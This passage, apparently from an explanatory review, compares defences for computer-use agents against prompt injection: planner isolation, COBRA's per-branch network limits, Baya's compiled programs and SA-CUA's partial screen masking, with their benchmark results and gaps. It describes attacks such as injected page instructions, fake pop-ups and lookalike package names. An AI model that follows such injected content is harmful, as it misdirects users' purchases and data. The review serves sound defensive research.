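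Foerster and colleagues also report that isolation improves the performance of small models by up to 19%. UI-TARS completed 24.4% of all tasks alone and 29.0% with the planner, but the planner again had more attempts, this time three. Both figures include 30 tasks that the benchmark automatically counts as successes. Without those tasks, and with one attempt each, UI-TARS completed 17.7% alone and 15.0% with the planner.

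The planner matters more than the perception model. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had completed, the success rate within five attempts was between 65.0% and 68.3% with all three perception models. When the researchers compared nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 12, Grok-4 completed 10 and none of the others completed more than 6. The researchers expect the design to become more useful as models get better at reasoning. This is plausible, but GPT-5.1 completed only half as many tasks as GPT-5, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better planner. With so few tasks, chance may have affected these results.

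The isolated agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the ordinary one, or 6.6 times as many with the additional checks. Another planner wrote one step at a time and saw only yes-or-no answers about the screen. It completed about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it had to reread the whole history at every step.

In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) independently tested Foerster and colleagues' design on 36 OSWorld tasks with newer planners. The design completed 8.3% of the tasks, compared with 58.3% for an ordinary agent. They used their own test setup and prompts and didn't count the best of five attempts, so their result is closer to Foerster and colleagues' single-attempt rate of 15.0% than to the headline figure of 57%. None of their attacks on the design succeeded.

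### Can most work be planned in advance?

The failures give some support to the objection that such plans suit only predictable work. Of the tasks that Claude had completed as an ordinary agent, the isolated version completed 11 of 12 in VS Code, a code editor, but only 4 of 13 in a spreadsheet program and none of 4 in the media player VLC.

One problem is that the starting point is unknown. A request such as "Increase font here" doesn't specify which program is open or what the user has selected, so the plan has to cover many possibilities.

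Planning ahead also fails when the route can't be guessed. On drugs.com, the link to natural products is in a list of drug categories, and the site's search results don't mention it by name. An ordinary agent can look around until it finds the link. Planners tended to give up on the site and go to other natural products databases they knew from training.

Some tasks are impossible under this design because their instructions are on the screen. If the user asks the agent to do whatever an email says, the planner would have to read the email before making a plan.

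Foerster and colleagues reply that computer tasks depend less on what appears on the screen than people assume. They found that plans written without seeing the screen often worked, especially after they instructed the planner to observe and verify. On the 60 UI-TARS tasks, these instructions raised the success rate within three attempts from 18.3% to 58.3%. However, they say that many OSWorld tasks don't depend on untrusted data, so the benchmark may make computer tasks look more predictable than they are.

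Piet and colleagues examined the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. They judged that a fixed program could complete 81% of them, and that the other 19% also needed a model to interpret content, for example to decide whether a review was negative. No task required new instructions from the site. But they classified the tasks by hand instead of running an agent, and assumed that each website offered a complete set of trustworthy functions, such as "search products" or "post comment". The functions that WebArena's forum provides cover only 33% of its tasks.

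Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) filled such gaps by hand in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* and tested a working agent called Baya. It completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks, compared with 55.1% for an ordinary browser agent and 66.7% for one that could also use website functions. No attack succeeded on WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections in web pages. Baya can revise a program that fails, but its planner receives only restricted error messages and no website content.

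These results suggest that the sequence of steps is often predictable even when the screen isn't. A planner that knows a site's functions doesn't have to guess where a link will be, and the program doesn't need a perception model to find it. This approach would suit the office-supplies agent if someone built and maintained the functions for its shop. A seller could still influence which chair the agent chooses, because Chow and colleagues don't try to prevent attacks that change the outcome of a permitted step.

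### Limits for every branch

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) prevent the planner from seeing the screen and add limits to each branch before the plan runs. Their system, COBRA, can specify which sites a branch may contact, which operations it may perform there and which values it may send.

COBRA checks the network requests that clicks cause, rather than the clicks themselves. In the invoice example, the cookie branch could allow requests only to the supplier's site. If the agent clicked a fake pop-up, the browser would try to contact the attacker's site, and COBRA would block the request. It could also block a payment of $80 when the plan allows only $40. When the agent leaves a branch, that branch's permissions expire.

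The researchers built a benchmark, STEER-Bench, in which an attack succeeds if a harmful request or tool call gets through. Attacks succeeded in 89.5% of the cases they could run against Foerster and colleagues' earlier design, and in none of 199 cases against COBRA. COBRA's result is zero partly by definition, because the benchmark counts violations of the limits that COBRA enforces. Zingrillo and colleagues also assume that attackers can't adapt to the specific plan, whereas the earlier study assumed that attackers could roughly predict it.

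COBRA needs a description of a site's operations to set precise limits, and few sites publish one. Without these descriptions, COBRA can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. In a test with 19 attacks from WASP, it blocked all 19 when it had descriptions. Without them, it blocked only the 5 that contacted another site, and the 14 that misused the same site succeeded. COBRA also can't check a price that appears on the page but not in the request.

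With GPT-5 as the planner and UI-TARS viewing the screen, COBRA completed 36.8% of 361 tasks within five attempts, compared with 23.5% for UI-TARS alone. But when Claude Sonnet 5 did both jobs, COBRA completed 38.8%, while Sonnet 5 as an ordinary agent completed 51.0%. Isolation thus reduces a capable model's successes by about a quarter.

### Letting the planner see part of the screen

Seip and colleagues relax the separation in their system, SA-CUA, by giving the planner screenshots with everything hidden except regions that outsiders can't change, such as a browser's toolbar. The system finds these regions with rules based on the accessibility tree. A wallpaper normally has no entry in that tree that could make it visible, so the planner shouldn't see it.

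Sometimes the planner needs a value from a hidden region. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. Before the planner sees this name, it has to supply the expected name from its own knowledge or another trusted source. A program then compares the two names and reveals the one in the post only if they match. An attacker's package with a similar name would fail the comparison, however convincing the post was.

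No attack succeeded against SA-CUA. With one of the two planners tested, it completed 86.2% of a set of tasks with injected instructions, compared with 18.5% for Foerster and colleagues' design and 95.4% for an ordinary agent. On OSWorld tasks without attacks, SA-CUA completed 30.6% or 38.9%, depending on the planner, while the ordinary agent completed 58.3%. The attacks used readable text, so the results don't measure how well SA-CUA withstands adversarial perturbations.

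The system's security depends on hiding every region an outsider can change from the planner. In a test on 160 labelled screens, the rules never revealed free text from outsiders, but they hid 62% to 77% of the trusted content. Other systems divide the screen differently. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) relies on website owners to mark untrusted content, and *Secure-CUA* (2026) uses handwritten rules for each application. If an owner or rule writer overlooks an untrusted region, its content reaches the planner.

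Some information can't be checked against an independent source. If a user asks for a laptop that meets a certain condition, the only evidence may be the seller's own description. SA-CUA then can't complete the purchase unless the user confirms it or gives up the protection.
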